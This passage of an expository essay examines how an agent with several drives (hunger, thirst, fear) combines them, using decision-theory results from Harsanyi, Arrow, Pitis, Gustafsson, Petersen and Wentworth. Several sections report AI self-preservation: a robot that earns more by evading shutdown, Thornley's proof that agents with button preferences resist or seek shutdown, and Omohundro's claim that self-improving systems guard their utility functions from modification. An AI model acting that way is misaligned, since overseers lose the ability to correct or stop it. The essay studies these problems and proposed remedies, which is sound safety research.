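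This violates independence. The agent is indifferent between the seed and the puddle, so independence requires it to remain indifferent when each is mixed with the same 50% chance of the seed. Mixing the seed with itself gives the seed for sure, while mixing the puddle with the seed gives the coin flip, which the agent prefers.

If the coin lands on the seed, the agent prefers to flip again, because the lower of the two drives' values is 0 for going to the seed and 5 for flipping again. The same is true after the next flip. If each flip reduced both drives' values by 0.1, the agent would keep losing value and never eat or drink.

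In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a coin flip to object to Harsanyi. Suppose a decision maker must give one indivisible good to either Robbie or Bobbie. Many people think flipping a coin is better than picking one of them, because it gives both a chance. But if giving it to Robbie is as good as giving it to Bobbie, Harsanyi's premises imply that flipping is no better than either. *Fairness, risk preferences and independence: impossibility theorems* shows that even very weak concerns for fair chances conflict with independence.

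Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, defend the preference for flipping. They suggest that half a chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. They also deny that someone with this preference has to keep flipping. A *myopic* chooser, who does whatever seems best at each moment, might flip forever, but a *resolute* chooser makes a plan and sticks to it, so if the coin favors Robbie, he gets the good. The usual objection is that a rational choice should depend only on what can still happen. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that someone who values chances can reasonably care about the chances people have already had.

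This defense is much less convincing for drives. Bobbie may accept losing because the procedure was fair, but a thirsty mouse is no better off for having nearly gone to the puddle. It matters more that the mouse drinks soon. If thirst grows while the mouse eats, the value of the puddle grows too, and a mouse that follows a plain weighted sum will eventually go there without a coin toss.

### Arrow's theorem and modules without a shared scale

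Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that an agent which meets his premises has weights, but it gives no method for choosing them. In *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) argued that no fully satisfactory arbitration rule can do without weights and use only each module's preferences. They treated the modules as voters and applied an impossibility theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

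As Simpkins and Isbell present the argument, an ideal rule would have five properties:

- **Universality:** it works for any set of modules.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers the same action, the agent takes it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** whether the agent ranks A above B doesn't depend on whether C is available.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one module's Q-values by a constant doesn't change the agent's choice.
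- **Non-dictatorship:** no module always gets its way.

If there are three or more actions, no rule has all five.

Majority voting is scale-invariant because it ignores the size of the modules' values, but it can produce a cycle. In the earlier table of three places, the rankings from best to worst were field, den, pond for hunger; pond, field, den for thirst; and den, pond, field for fear. Two of the three modules prefer the pond to the field, two prefer the den to the pond, and two prefer the field to the den. This cycle runs in the opposite direction from the one under the worst-loss rule. To break it, the designer could consider how strongly each module prefers one place to another, which requires a shared scale, or let one module decide, which makes it a dictator.

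Adding Q-values, as shown earlier, violates scale invariance, and the consequences can be serious. Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, gives the example of a rabbit with a wolf between it and its food. Correcting a small slip in his arithmetic, the values are:

| | Toward the wolf | Away from the wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Food module | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Wolf module | −0.40 | 0.95 |
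| Sum | 0.40 | 1.57 |
| Sum with food values × 10 | 7.60 | 7.15 |

The rabbit runs away in the first case. In the second, it walks into the wolf.

Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems are compatible because they concern different problems. Harsanyi starts with one set of drives and an agent whose preferences are already settled, and shows that some weighted sum of the drives fits those preferences. Arrow's theorem concerns a general procedure for turning any set of preferences into a decision. Together they imply that the weights must come from something other than the drives' own unscaled values, such as a designer, an overall score or natural selection. Mongin (1994) restated Harsanyi's theorem as a result about general procedures, which makes it easier to compare with other arguments for summing utilities.

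Bhat and colleagues propose treating arbitration as *scheduling*. An arbiter decides which module controls the agent and when, much as an operating system divides a processor's time among programs, instead of comparing how much each module values an action. The designer must state the trade-offs between modules explicitly, for example by giving hunger two turns for every turn that thirst gets. Bhat and colleagues call the arbiter a "benevolent dictator" and leave its algorithm open. The Arbi-Q method, with its hand-written reward for the arbiter, was a later attempt to supply one.

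Scheduling avoids the need for comparable Q-values, but it can lead to the dominated outcome in the fruit example. If the hunger module always takes the seed and the thirst module always takes the puddle, an equal schedule yields 5 for each drive. No schedule can yield 6 for each, because neither module ever chooses the fruit. Independently written modules may be easier to combine this way, but the agent gives up some compromise actions.

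### Drives with different discount rates

Even if a designer chooses suitable weights, a weighted sum may fail over time because some drives may discount the future more steeply than others. Pitis proved that an agent can't generally combine drives with different discount rates into one *Markovian* reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action.

His example is an agent that works or plays each day. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 on the play scale, with a discount factor of 0.5. Working gives a reward of 0.3 on the work scale, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals with equal weights:

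| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the next day, the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up always playing, which has the lowest value of the four plans.

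The agent changes its plan because it discounts the two rewards at different rates. A one-day delay multiplies the value of playing by 0.5 and the value of working by 0.9. Playing today is worth 0.5 and working today is worth 0.3. Today, the agent values playing tomorrow at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so it plans to work. The next morning the values are 0.5 and 0.3 again, so it plays. The agent has no cyclic preferences on any given day, and nobody is exploiting it.

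Pitis's theorem adds *dynamic consistency* to Harsanyi's premises, which means the agent must rank tomorrow's options the same way today as it will tomorrow. He also requires the method to work for any set of drives and to give each drive some influence. No Markovian combination meets all these requirements when the drives' discount factors can differ.

The core of the proof is short. Suppose the agent's next action is settled and it is comparing two possible futures after that. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences in value between those futures for the two drives, measured tomorrow. By Harsanyi's theorem, the agent's own difference tomorrow is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂. Viewed from today, each drive's difference shrinks by that drive's discount factor, γ₁ or γ₂. If the agent is consistent and has a discount factor γ of its own, then

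w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂ = γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂).

This equation must hold for every pair of futures. If drive 2 is indifferent between them, d₂ is 0 and the equation gives γ₁ = γ. If drive 1 is indifferent, the equation gives γ₂ = γ. The two drives must therefore have the same discount factor. In the example, γ would have to equal both 0.5 and 0.9.

When all the drives share one discount factor, the agent can simply add their rewards. Russell and Zimdars's result about summed values depends on this condition, and Simpkins and Isbell met it by using a discount factor of 0.9 throughout.

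### Pitis's repair and its limits

Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on the past. After every step, the agent multiplies each drive's weight by

γᵢ / γ,

where γᵢ is that drive's discount factor and γ is the agent's own. It needs to remember only one extra number for each drive, not its whole history.

In the example, both weights start at 1. If the agent sets γ to 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls to 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, on the second day. Playing is then worth 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.28 and working is worth 0.3, so the agent works. The weight on play keeps falling, so the agent also works every day after that and carries out the plan worth 3.20.

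The repair restores a single utility function whose expected value the agent maximizes, but in a weaker sense, because the function ranks states together with the remembered numbers. Two agents in the same place with the same needs may choose differently because they have different pasts. A fixed formula determines how the weights change, so the function makes definite predictions, unlike a utility function invented to fit any behavior. The formula leaves the agent's own discount factor open, and Pitis regards choosing it as a question of values that his axioms don't settle.

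A more serious drawback is that the agent's first preferences control it forever. After ten days, the weight on play is about 0.3% of the weight on work. This might suit someone who wants to stop procrastinating. But if an animal followed the same rule, and its hunger discounted the future steeply while its fear did not, it might starve in its burrow. Its hunger would soon have almost no weight, because the later weights would depend on how little the original hunger valued distant meals.

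Pitis discusses this problem and proposes *historical discounting*. After each update, the agent mixes the old weight with a fresh one:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ / γ) + (1 − η) × fresh weight,

where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the first day's preferences rule forever, and at η = 0 each day starts afresh. Pitis tested this in a version of the example where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. With η = 0.9, the best plan was to play once, work for 14 steps and then play every tenth step. This was worth 3.105 by the standards of the first day, close to the maximum of 3.20. With η = 0, the agent played for the first five steps and scored only 2.635. A value of η slightly below 1 therefore preserves most of the original plan's value but gives up strict dynamic consistency.

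Another option is to reset the weights every *N* steps. In the work-and-play example, the agent would then play once every *N* steps. Playing once and then working for 30 steps already beats always working, whatever happens afterward, so the first day's planner loses little by giving up control later.

### Whether real drives meet the premises

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that an agent with many drives, taken as a whole, already satisfies the expected utility axioms, so it can't show that such an agent must become a utility maximizer. It shows what form the agent's utility function must take if the agent satisfies them. A defender of expected utility still needs a coherence argument for that assumption, and the bees and roundworms with circular preferences may be counterexamples to it.

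Some artificial agents meet all the premises by design, such as one that adds up the values of Sarsa modules with a shared discount factor. Humphrys's robot is further from meeting them. In some versions, each module received only the information relevant to it, so the modules could differ about what was likely to happen. The robot's best arbitration rule also compared losses instead of adding values.

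Animal drives probably violate Pareto indifference as well, because needs interact. Keramati and Gutkin's formula for an animal's distance from its set points illustrates this. With the exponents used earlier, an animal that is 3 units short of both food and water is at a distance of √162, or about 12.7, and an animal that is 3 units short of only one is at a distance of 9. Now compare two gambles:

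| Gamble | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Even chance of lacking both or neither | (12.7 + 0) / 2 ≈ 6.4 |
| Even chance of lacking only food or only water | (9 + 9) / 2 = 9 |

Both gambles carry the same even chance of a given food shortage, and the same even chance of a given water shortage. If each drive depends only on its own shortage, neither hunger nor thirst gives the animal a reason to choose one gamble over the other. The animal still prefers the first gamble, because that gamble has the smaller average distance. The animal maximizes a single expected value, but that value isn't a weighted sum of one value for hunger and one for thirst. A real animal might have the opposite preference if it could survive either shortage but not both at once.

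We could keep the premise by letting hunger's utility depend on body water too, but the hunger module would then have to track water, which would reduce the advantage of separate modules. A weighted sum may still be a good approximation for needs that interact only slightly.

Discount rates are harder to assess. An animal may have to respond to a cat within a second, whereas it can often wait for a meal. This doesn't prove that it discounts future safety more steeply than future food, because the danger from the cat is closer in time. To find out, experimenters would have to measure how the animal values food, water and safety at several delays while keeping its needs constant.

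Completeness is the axiom that real drives seem least likely to satisfy. An animal may have no settled exchange rate between food and danger, and a designer may not want to impose one. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, extends the theorem to such cases. Under Pareto indifference, a set of weighted sums replaces the single sum, and the agent prefers one option to another only if no sum in the set ranks it lower.

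In the fruit example, suppose the weight on hunger can be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, with the rest on thirst. The seed is then worth between 4.5 and 5.5, so the fruit, at 6, is better under every weighting. If the range is 0.3 to 0.7, the seed is worth between 3 and 7, and the agent has no ranking between the two. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study groups in which some members withhold judgment about a choice. They also arrive at weighted sums, one for each combination of the members' possible utility functions. Dropping completeness therefore keeps the weights but lets an agent leave them partly undecided.

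## Priorities, vetoes and incomplete preferences

A weighted sum needs an exchange rate between drives, such as how many crumbs of seed make up for a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of meeting the cat. A designer who can't or won't set such a rate can simply rank the drives and have the agent consult a lower one only to break ties, which violates continuity. Another simple option is to give every drive a veto, which violates completeness.

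### Strict priority

Suppose a mouse ranks safety from predators above food. It compares options by the chance of capture and considers food only if those chances are exactly equal. This is a *lexicographic* ordering, named after the way dictionaries order words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters match.

This ordering violates continuity because no odds make the mouse indifferent between staying hungry in its burrow and taking a gamble between a safe meal and capture. The mouse prefers the burrow if there is any chance of capture and the meal if there is none.

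The mouse is still safe from money pumps. It accepts a trade only if the trade makes it safer, or leaves it equally safe and better fed. Any series of such trades therefore leaves it safer than at the start, or equally safe with more food, so it can't end up back where it began but with less food. This also holds for gambles, because the mouse still takes ordinary averages for each drive. Its preferences therefore satisfy independence, and the plan that is best in the morning remains best at every later point the mouse might reach.

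Gustafsson comes close to a money pump by making the danger tiny. If the mouse has ten seeds and a one-in-a-billion chance of capture, it will give up nine seeds to remove that chance. It would give up the same nine seeds to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance. The mouse still gets a slight reduction in risk, and Gustafsson concedes that a rule against such trades may be less compelling than a rule against giving something up for what one could have kept anyway. One could also reply that the trade is fair if safety matters infinitely more than food. Gustafsson answers that such an agent should give up any finite amount of food for any reduction in risk, however small, which seems fanatical.

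Fanaticism is a practical problem even without a trader. Two paths across a yard almost never carry exactly the same risk, so the food they lead to almost never affects the choice. If the mouse estimates risk with some error, the error will usually determine which of two about equally safe paths it takes. And if the top drive covers only predators, the mouse will starve in its burrow, because every trip outside adds a little danger. Robots with fixed priorities, including those with subsumption layers, avoid this because their higher-priority behaviors stay inactive until something triggers them.

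### Adding a threshold

An obvious fix is to ignore small differences in risk. The mouse could treat two places as equally safe if their chances of capture differ by at most one percentage point, and then go to the one with more food.

| Place | Chance of capture | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Burrow | 0% | 0 |
| Hedge | 0.8% | 3 |
| Field | 1.6% | 6 |

The mouse prefers the hedge to the burrow and the field to the hedge, because each step adds only 0.8 points of risk. But it prefers the burrow to the field, because the field is 1.6 points riskier. The repair has made the mouse's preferences cyclic, so the money pump from the dean's office now works on it.

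The mouse could avoid the cycle with a fixed limit, such as treating every risk below 1% as zero. But then it will accept every trip with a 0.9% chance of capture, and over 100 such trips its chance of capture is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%.

The mouse could apply the limit to its plan for the whole day, but then it would change its mind. Suppose it plans to visit the field if it rains, and the chance of rain is 50%. The visit has a 1.6% risk, so in the morning the plan has a risk of only 0.8%, which is within the limit. If it rains, the risk becomes 1.6%, which is over the limit, and the mouse stays home. Any seed it gave up in the morning to prepare for the trip is wasted. This violates independence, since mixing the trip with a 50% chance of staying home reverses the mouse's preference.

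### Ranking human control first

Strict priority has attracted AI researchers because some instructions seem too important to trade against a task. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply it to an instruction to shut down. Suppose a robot gets 100 points for obeying the instruction and 150 for finishing its task. The robot then does better by evading shutdown. Increasing the reward for obedience doesn't solve the problem, because a more valuable task could still outweigh it. Benavoli et al. therefore propose ranking obedience above the task, whatever the task is worth, which means giving up continuity.

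They also make the preference depend on the human's instruction. The robot should prefer shutting down if told to shut down, and running if told to run. A fixed preference for either would give it a reason to interfere with the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues note that this dependence is simple to state but hard to learn from examples of human preferences.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own AI models, from September 2026, likewise ranks human control above finishing a task. The effect of such a ranking depends on what its top level measures. If it measures the probability of ever disobeying, a robot that follows it strictly would drop any task to check once more that no instruction had arrived. If it only rules out acts that defy an instruction already given, most acts pass equally well and the robot chooses among them based on the task. The second version resembles the rule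 in Crabbe's simulations under which the agent excluded some moves because of the danger and chose among the rest based on the goal. But it gives little guidance on an act that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of interfering with human control, and a designer who permits some such acts has to set a threshold.

### A veto for every drive

Under mutual veto, no drive outranks another. The agent moves from its current option to another only if the new option is better for at least one drive and worse for none. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes such an agent as a committee that must agree unanimously to any change.

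Here is a made-up mouse with two drives:

| | Ditch | Field | Pond | Orchard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Thirst | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The mouse starts in the ditch. If it finds the field first, it goes there and later ignores the pond, because moving would lower its score for hunger. If it finds the pond first, it goes there and later ignores the field. The mouse's preferences are *path-dependent*, because where it goes depends on which place it finds first. From either place it would still move to the orchard.

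These preferences are *incomplete* because the mouse neither ranks the field and the pond nor values them exactly equally. Philosophers call this a *preferential gap*. Adding a small bonus to one option distinguishes a gap from a tie. If the mouse were exactly indifferent, one extra crumb in the field would draw it away from the pond, but with a gap it stays at the pond despite the crumb. No utility function can represent this by giving equal scores to options the mouse doesn't rank, because the pond would have to score the same as the field both with and without the crumb, yet the mouse prefers the field with the crumb.

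A trader can't lead the mouse in a circle, because every move raises at least one drive's score and lowers none. Wentworth also argues the converse, that any preferences without cycles over finitely many options could come from a committee of this kind. The committee has one member for each complete ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers A to B, every member ranks A higher. If it has no preference between them, at least one member ranks A higher and at least one ranks B higher, so some member will block a move in either direction. Far fewer members are often enough, and the mouse needs only two.

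Some path-dependent preferences look cyclic until one describes the agent's state more fully. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The contradiction disappears if "New York, via Washington" and "New York, via Philadelphia" are separate states. He gives financial markets as a real example. Traders can't exploit an efficient market, but the trades it accepts depend on how wealth is spread among its participants, which depends on past trades.

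The veto rule protects whatever the agent has now. This makes sense for a pizza topping, one of Wentworth's examples, but less so for a starving animal. A mouse that stays in its burrow keeps getting hungrier, so staying doesn't preserve its current state, and a veto by fear could keep it there until it dies. A milder rule would allow only a limited range of weights on hunger, as in the extension of Harsanyi's theorem to incomplete preferences. The veto rule is roughly the extreme case in which the weight can be anything from 0 to 1.

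### Gambles between options with no ranking

Wentworth left uncertainty out of his argument, and uncertainty raises a question that philosophers still dispute. Suppose a mouse has a preferential gap between seed and water. A coin flip has decided which of two burrows holds the seed and which the water, and the mouse doesn't know the result. Someone then adds a crumb to the right-hand burrow.

*Stochastic dominance* favors going right, because the right-hand burrow offers the same chances of seed and water as the left, plus a crumb. But suppose the mouse considers each result of the coin separately. If the seed is on the left, the water and crumb are on the right. If the water is on the left, the seed and crumb are on the right. The mouse has no preference in either case, so one could argue that it may go left.

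In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) defend a weak dominance principle called Competitiveness against a rival theory. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues for the opposite side in cases like the two burrows. A mouse with vetoes goes right if each drive scores the gamble by its average, since the crumb helps hunger and doesn't affect thirst. If each drive could veto the gamble because of a single coin result, the mouse would turn down a free crumb. Averaging seems better for an agent that will face many such choices, because the crumbs add up while the coin results even out.

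### A money pump against incomplete preferences

An agent with a preferential gap can lose money if it treats the gap as permission to choose either option. Suppose it holds a voucher for seed and has no preference between seed and water, even if a coin or two is added to or taken from either. It is free to swap the seed for water, and then to swap the water for seed minus one coin. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with what it had at the start, less one coin. The trader can't rely on it making both, though, because it might just as well keep the water.

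Gustafsson constructs a series of offers that a cautious agent has to fall for. Adapted to the vouchers, the offers come in this order, and the agent knows them all in advance:

1. Keep the seed for good by paying one coin, which ends the trading.
2. Keep the seed for good by paying two coins, which also ends the trading.
3. Swap the seed for water at no charge and stop.
4. Swap the seed for water and pay one coin.

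An agent that refuses all four keeps the seed for free. But consider how it reasons backward from the end.

At offer 4, it has no preference between seed and water minus a coin, so it might take either. At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave it with water minus a coin, which is worse than the free water on offer. Refusing can't lead to anything it prefers to free water, so it accepts. Offer 2 is then a choice between seed minus two coins and water, and it might take either. At offer 1, refusing could therefore leave it with seed minus two coins, which is worse than seed minus one coin. The only other result of refusing is water, which it doesn't prefer to seed minus one coin, so it pays the coin.

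The argument depends on how the agent behaves when it has no preference. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still available should matter then. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley rejects this assumption for artificial agents and suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down.

With this policy, the agent won't take water minus one coin at offer 4, because it has already turned down free water, so it keeps the seed. At offer 2, it won't accept seed minus two coins, because it has already turned down seed minus one. Since it knows both facts in advance, it no longer has to guard against losing two coins and has no reason to pay one.

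Gustafsson considers a similar policy and objects that the options already turned down are sunk costs. At offer 4, the free water is gone, and it is hard to see why its former availability should count against water minus a coin. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that rationality *requires* the policy. But the claim about AI is that sufficiently advanced agents *will* have complete preferences, and resisting that claim only takes a policy that an advanced agent with incomplete preferences could follow. This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, since it only settles choices that they leave open. It does require the agent to remember what it refused.

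### What Petersen proved

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turned the idea into a precise rule called *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. The rule applies to plans, which specify what the agent will do at every point it might reach. The agent first finds the plans that its preferences allow among those still available. It then discards any that are worse than a plan that was available earlier, and picks freely from the rest.

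The first step uses a rule from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent removes every option that is worse than another, then removes any option exactly tied with one it has removed, and repeats this as needed. The rule always leaves at least one option if the agent is *Suzumura consistent*, which means that its preferences never form a cycle (A at least as good as B, B at least as good as C, and so on back to A) containing a strict preference. This condition is weaker than transitivity and doesn't require completeness.

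Petersen proved that an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain. The result requires several assumptions:

- The agent is Suzumura consistent, and its preferences over final outcomes don't change along the way.
- There are finitely many choices, and the agent knows what they could be.
- It has definite probabilities for uncertain events.
- If it simply picks its favorite plan at each step, the probability of an event must not depend on what it plans to do afterward. An agent that reasons backward from the end doesn't need this last condition.

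Petersen showed that an agent that reasons backward with Bradley's rule alone can still miss a sure gain, so it also needs the comparison with earlier plans.

The agent that paid for a new voucher whenever its hunger overtook its thirst violates the assumption of stable preferences. A mouse whose thirst grows during the day can satisfy that assumption only if outcomes include the mouse's condition, including how thirsty it is, as they do under Gustafsson's definition.

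Petersen also asked whether the rule would gradually turn the agent into one with complete preferences, which is called *trammelling*. No trammelling occurs if the agent learns that it has more choices ahead but they lead to the same possible outcomes. If new outcomes appear, some trammelling may occur, but only to a limited extent. When the outcomes divide into classes, and the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but none from different classes, the agent always remains free to choose the best outcome of any class.

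This limit doesn't apply to the mouse with two drives. The mouse can compare the ditch with the field and the ditch with the pond, but not the field with the pond, so its options don't divide into such classes. The result applies better to agents built for the purpose than to agents whose preference gaps come from vetoes.

### Agreements between drives

Wentworth later changed his mind about vetoes, after the AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that a committee could do better by its members' own standards. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, explain the argument with two people choosing a pizza. It also works for a mouse with these scores:

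| | Log | Seed patch | Berry bush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Thirst | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The bush is better than the log for both drives, but the mouse can't compare either with the seed patch. Suppose that on a quarter of days it wakes at the log and can move only to the patch. On the other days it wakes at the patch and can move only to the bush. Thirst vetoes the move to the patch and hunger vetoes the move to the bush, so the mouse never moves.

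If the agent suspended both vetoes, it would end up at the patch on a quarter of days and at the bush on the rest. Thirst would gain a lot, but hunger's average would fall from 2.5 to 2.25, so hunger would veto the agreement to suspend them. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize. The agent suspends thirst's veto with certainty and hunger's with probability 1/3, using a single draw at the start.

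| | Log | Seed patch | Berry bush | Average for hunger | Average for thirst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both vetoes | 25% | 75% | 0% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Suspend both | 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.50 |
| Suspend hunger's with probability 1/3 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 2.75 | 1.50 |

The last row keeps the probability of the patch at 75% and moves all of the log's probability to the bush. Both drives do better in expectation than under the vetoes.

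After the draw, the agent's preferences fit a utility function. If the draw suspends hunger's veto, the agent ranks the bush above the patch and the patch above the log. If it doesn't, the agent ranks both the patch and the bush above the log and keeps whichever of the two it has, as it could if it valued them equally. Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can make a similar agreement whenever it prefers B to A and can't compare C with either. Agents would therefore keep making such agreements until a utility function described them.

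They present this as an outline of a proof and list several gaps. The drives in the example look ahead when they make the agreement but not when they veto a move, though a designer or natural selection could do the planning for them. If the drives expect different opportunities, there may be no single probability that suits them both, although they might then gain from bets or insurance. The value of an option may also change over time. For example, a log is worth more if a better trade for it is likely to come along. In that case the drives would have to agree on a whole policy.

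The agreement also has to be binding. If the draw suspends hunger's veto, hunger averages 2.25, less than the 2.5 it had with both vetoes. If the draw leaves hunger's veto in place, the mouse is always at the patch and thirst averages 1, less than its original 1.25. Either way, one drive would do better if both vetoes were restored. An agent that can rewrite its own code might be able to enforce the agreement, but an animal's hunger and thirst have no way to make a binding agreement.

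Petersen denies that incomplete preferences make an agent choose dominated strategies, and the example shows how both sides can be partly right. The mouse loses because it judges each move separately and stays put by default. If it compared whole plans in advance, including randomized ones, it would see that never moving is worse for both drives than the plan in the last row. It would then reject never moving, without any agreement between the drives.

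But comparing whole plans also takes away much of the mouse's freedom. Suppose that on a third of days, chosen at random, it is willing to move only from the log, and on the others only from the patch. On its own, neither policy is worse for both drives than any other. Together they give each drive an average of about 2.17, while moving from both places every day gives the two drives 2.25 and 2.5. Over a long life in which the daily scores add up, a plan that avoids such losses has to maximize some weighted sum of hunger and thirst, for the reason given earlier with the seed, puddle and fruit. The mouse's preferences don't determine the weights, but once it settles on a plan, it acts as if it had them.

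Wentworth raised a related objection to Petersen's result. He argued that an agent following Dynamic Strong Maximality picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete, so trammelling still happens, but all at once. Petersen replied that picking one permitted plan doesn't reveal a preference for it, since the agent could pick another next time. Wentworth's description seems more useful for predicting what an agent will do during one long plan. Petersen's matters more for knowing what the agent would give up, before it commits to a plan, to get one outcome instead of another.

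### Gaps by design

That second question is why some AI researchers want incomplete preferences. Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. He also argued that an agent with enough preferences to be useful will often have one of these two. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists some of the assumptions, including transitivity, backward induction, and preferences that don't depend on which other options are available, and notes that philosophers have challenged each of them. Thornley's proposal drops completeness, so that the agent has a preferential gap between being shut down and continuing to run. Wentworth and Lorell consider their argument bad news for this proposal unless someone finds a way around it.

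Current training methods may also fail to capture gaps in people's preferences. Developers commonly show a person two answers from a language model, ask which is better, and train the model on the replies. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the person usually has no way to report that she can't compare the answers. If forced to choose, she may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, and they prove that she will then look less than fully rational to a system learning from her choices. In their model, a system that is too certain about what she wants may stop deferring to her. They recommend letting people report that they can't compare two answers, and building systems that can represent such a reply.

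## Whether a drive-based agent would become a utility maximizer

An agent with many drives might not act like a utility maximizer now but still become one later. Vetoes, fixed priorities and a tendency to stay put all leave the agent worse off in some situations, which gives someone a reason to change them. In an AI Impacts essay about a force for goal-directed behavior, Katja Grace describes three ways this could happen. The agent could reform its own preferences, its makers or its training could reform them, or more coherent rivals could outcompete it.

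Grace expects a reformed agent to resemble the original but to have more effect on the world, because it no longer works against itself. Competing drives are like two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns driving, so neither gets far.

In the comments on the AI Impacts essay, Grace and Shah narrowed their disagreement. In Grace's terms, an agent has goals *weakly* if it has some drive toward something at least some of the time, and *strongly* if its decisions maximize expected utility. Shah agreed that an agent with weak goals has a reason to develop strong ones. He doubted only that intelligence by itself gives an agent any goals, since a very capable expert system might not care about anything. An agent with hunger and thirst has weak goals from the start, so this doubt doesn't apply to it. Neither Shah nor Grace claimed to know how strong the pressure toward strong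 goals is.

### Two drives and one rewrite

Omohundro (2008) made the best-known argument that an agent would reform itself. In *The basic AI drives*, he argued that a goal-seeking system will try to model its own workings and improve itself, and that a self-improving system will then clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function. He made a similar prediction in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), where he described the end point as an architecture based on von Neumann's work in economics. He says these tendencies will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, so he doesn't rule out an agent that keeps its drives separate.

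The rewrite needs weights, and the argument doesn't specify where they come from. Suppose a program controls a simulated mouse and can replace its own arbitration rule. Each day the mouse visits one of four places, which always have the same made-up scores:

| | Seed patch | Berry bush | Melon patch | Puddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Thirst | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The two drives are equally strong and take turns controlling the mouse, so it alternates between the seed patch and the puddle. Each drive gets an average of 5. If the program instead maximized a weighted sum, with weight *w* on hunger and 1 − *w* on thirst, the mouse would go to the same place every day:

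| Weight on hunger | Place | Hunger | Thirst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.75 | Seed patch | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Berry bush | 8 | 6 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Melon patch | 6 | 8 |
| Below 0.25 | Puddle | 0 | 10 |

Let's say a drive consents to a rewrite if its average score wouldn't fall. Both drives then consent to any weight between 0.25 and 0.75. This supports Omohundro, because the old rule wasted food and water. But within that range, hunger scores higher with a weight above 0.5, and thirst scores higher with a weight below 0.5.

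If the drives are given equal weights because they are equally strong, the bush and the melon patch tie at 7, which doesn't determine which one to choose. What counts as equal also depends on the arbitrary units in which the program measures each drive.

The old arbitration rule therefore has to choose the weights for the new one. Under winner-take-all, the strongest drive at the moment of the rewrite determines the weights. If that is hunger, and only today's hunger score counts, the program gives hunger a weight above 0.75 and the mouse dies of thirst. A program that predicted how many meals the mouse would eat over its life would give thirst enough weight to keep it alive. Under mutual veto, the program adopts the first acceptable weights it considers and then keeps them, because any move between the bush and the melon patch would lower one drive's score. A coin toss between the two would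 give each drive an expected score of 7. Wentworth and Lorell proposed a similar randomized agreement for ending vetoes.

According to an abstract on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2007), almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification, though he discusses some exceptions. If a drive-based agent rewrote itself as a utility maximizer while thirsty, that temporary thirst could therefore affect its choices for the rest of its existence.

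Simple drives can't evaluate a rewrite of the agent's code. Thirst depends on body water and perhaps the sight of a puddle, and neither changes when the program considers new code. Some other part of the agent has to predict how much the mouse would eat and drink under each set of weights. A learning module can make such predictions, but only about actions it has had a chance to learn about, and an agent may rewrite itself only once. Omohundro's argument therefore applies best to an agent that already has a planner that takes all its drives into account together.

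### What would stop an agent from reforming itself

An agent that can plan still needs a reason to change how it makes choices. In one of Grace's examples, an AI assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership. If the assistant prefers its user to have more money, it has a reason to prevent this from happening again.

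The agent could do so without adopting a utility function for everything it cares about. For instance, it could compare each new gym membership offer with every membership it has already considered. This would fix the problem with gyms and leave its other preferences unchanged. Each repair removes one source of waste, so the agent would approach a single utility function only if it kept finding losses worth the effort to prevent.

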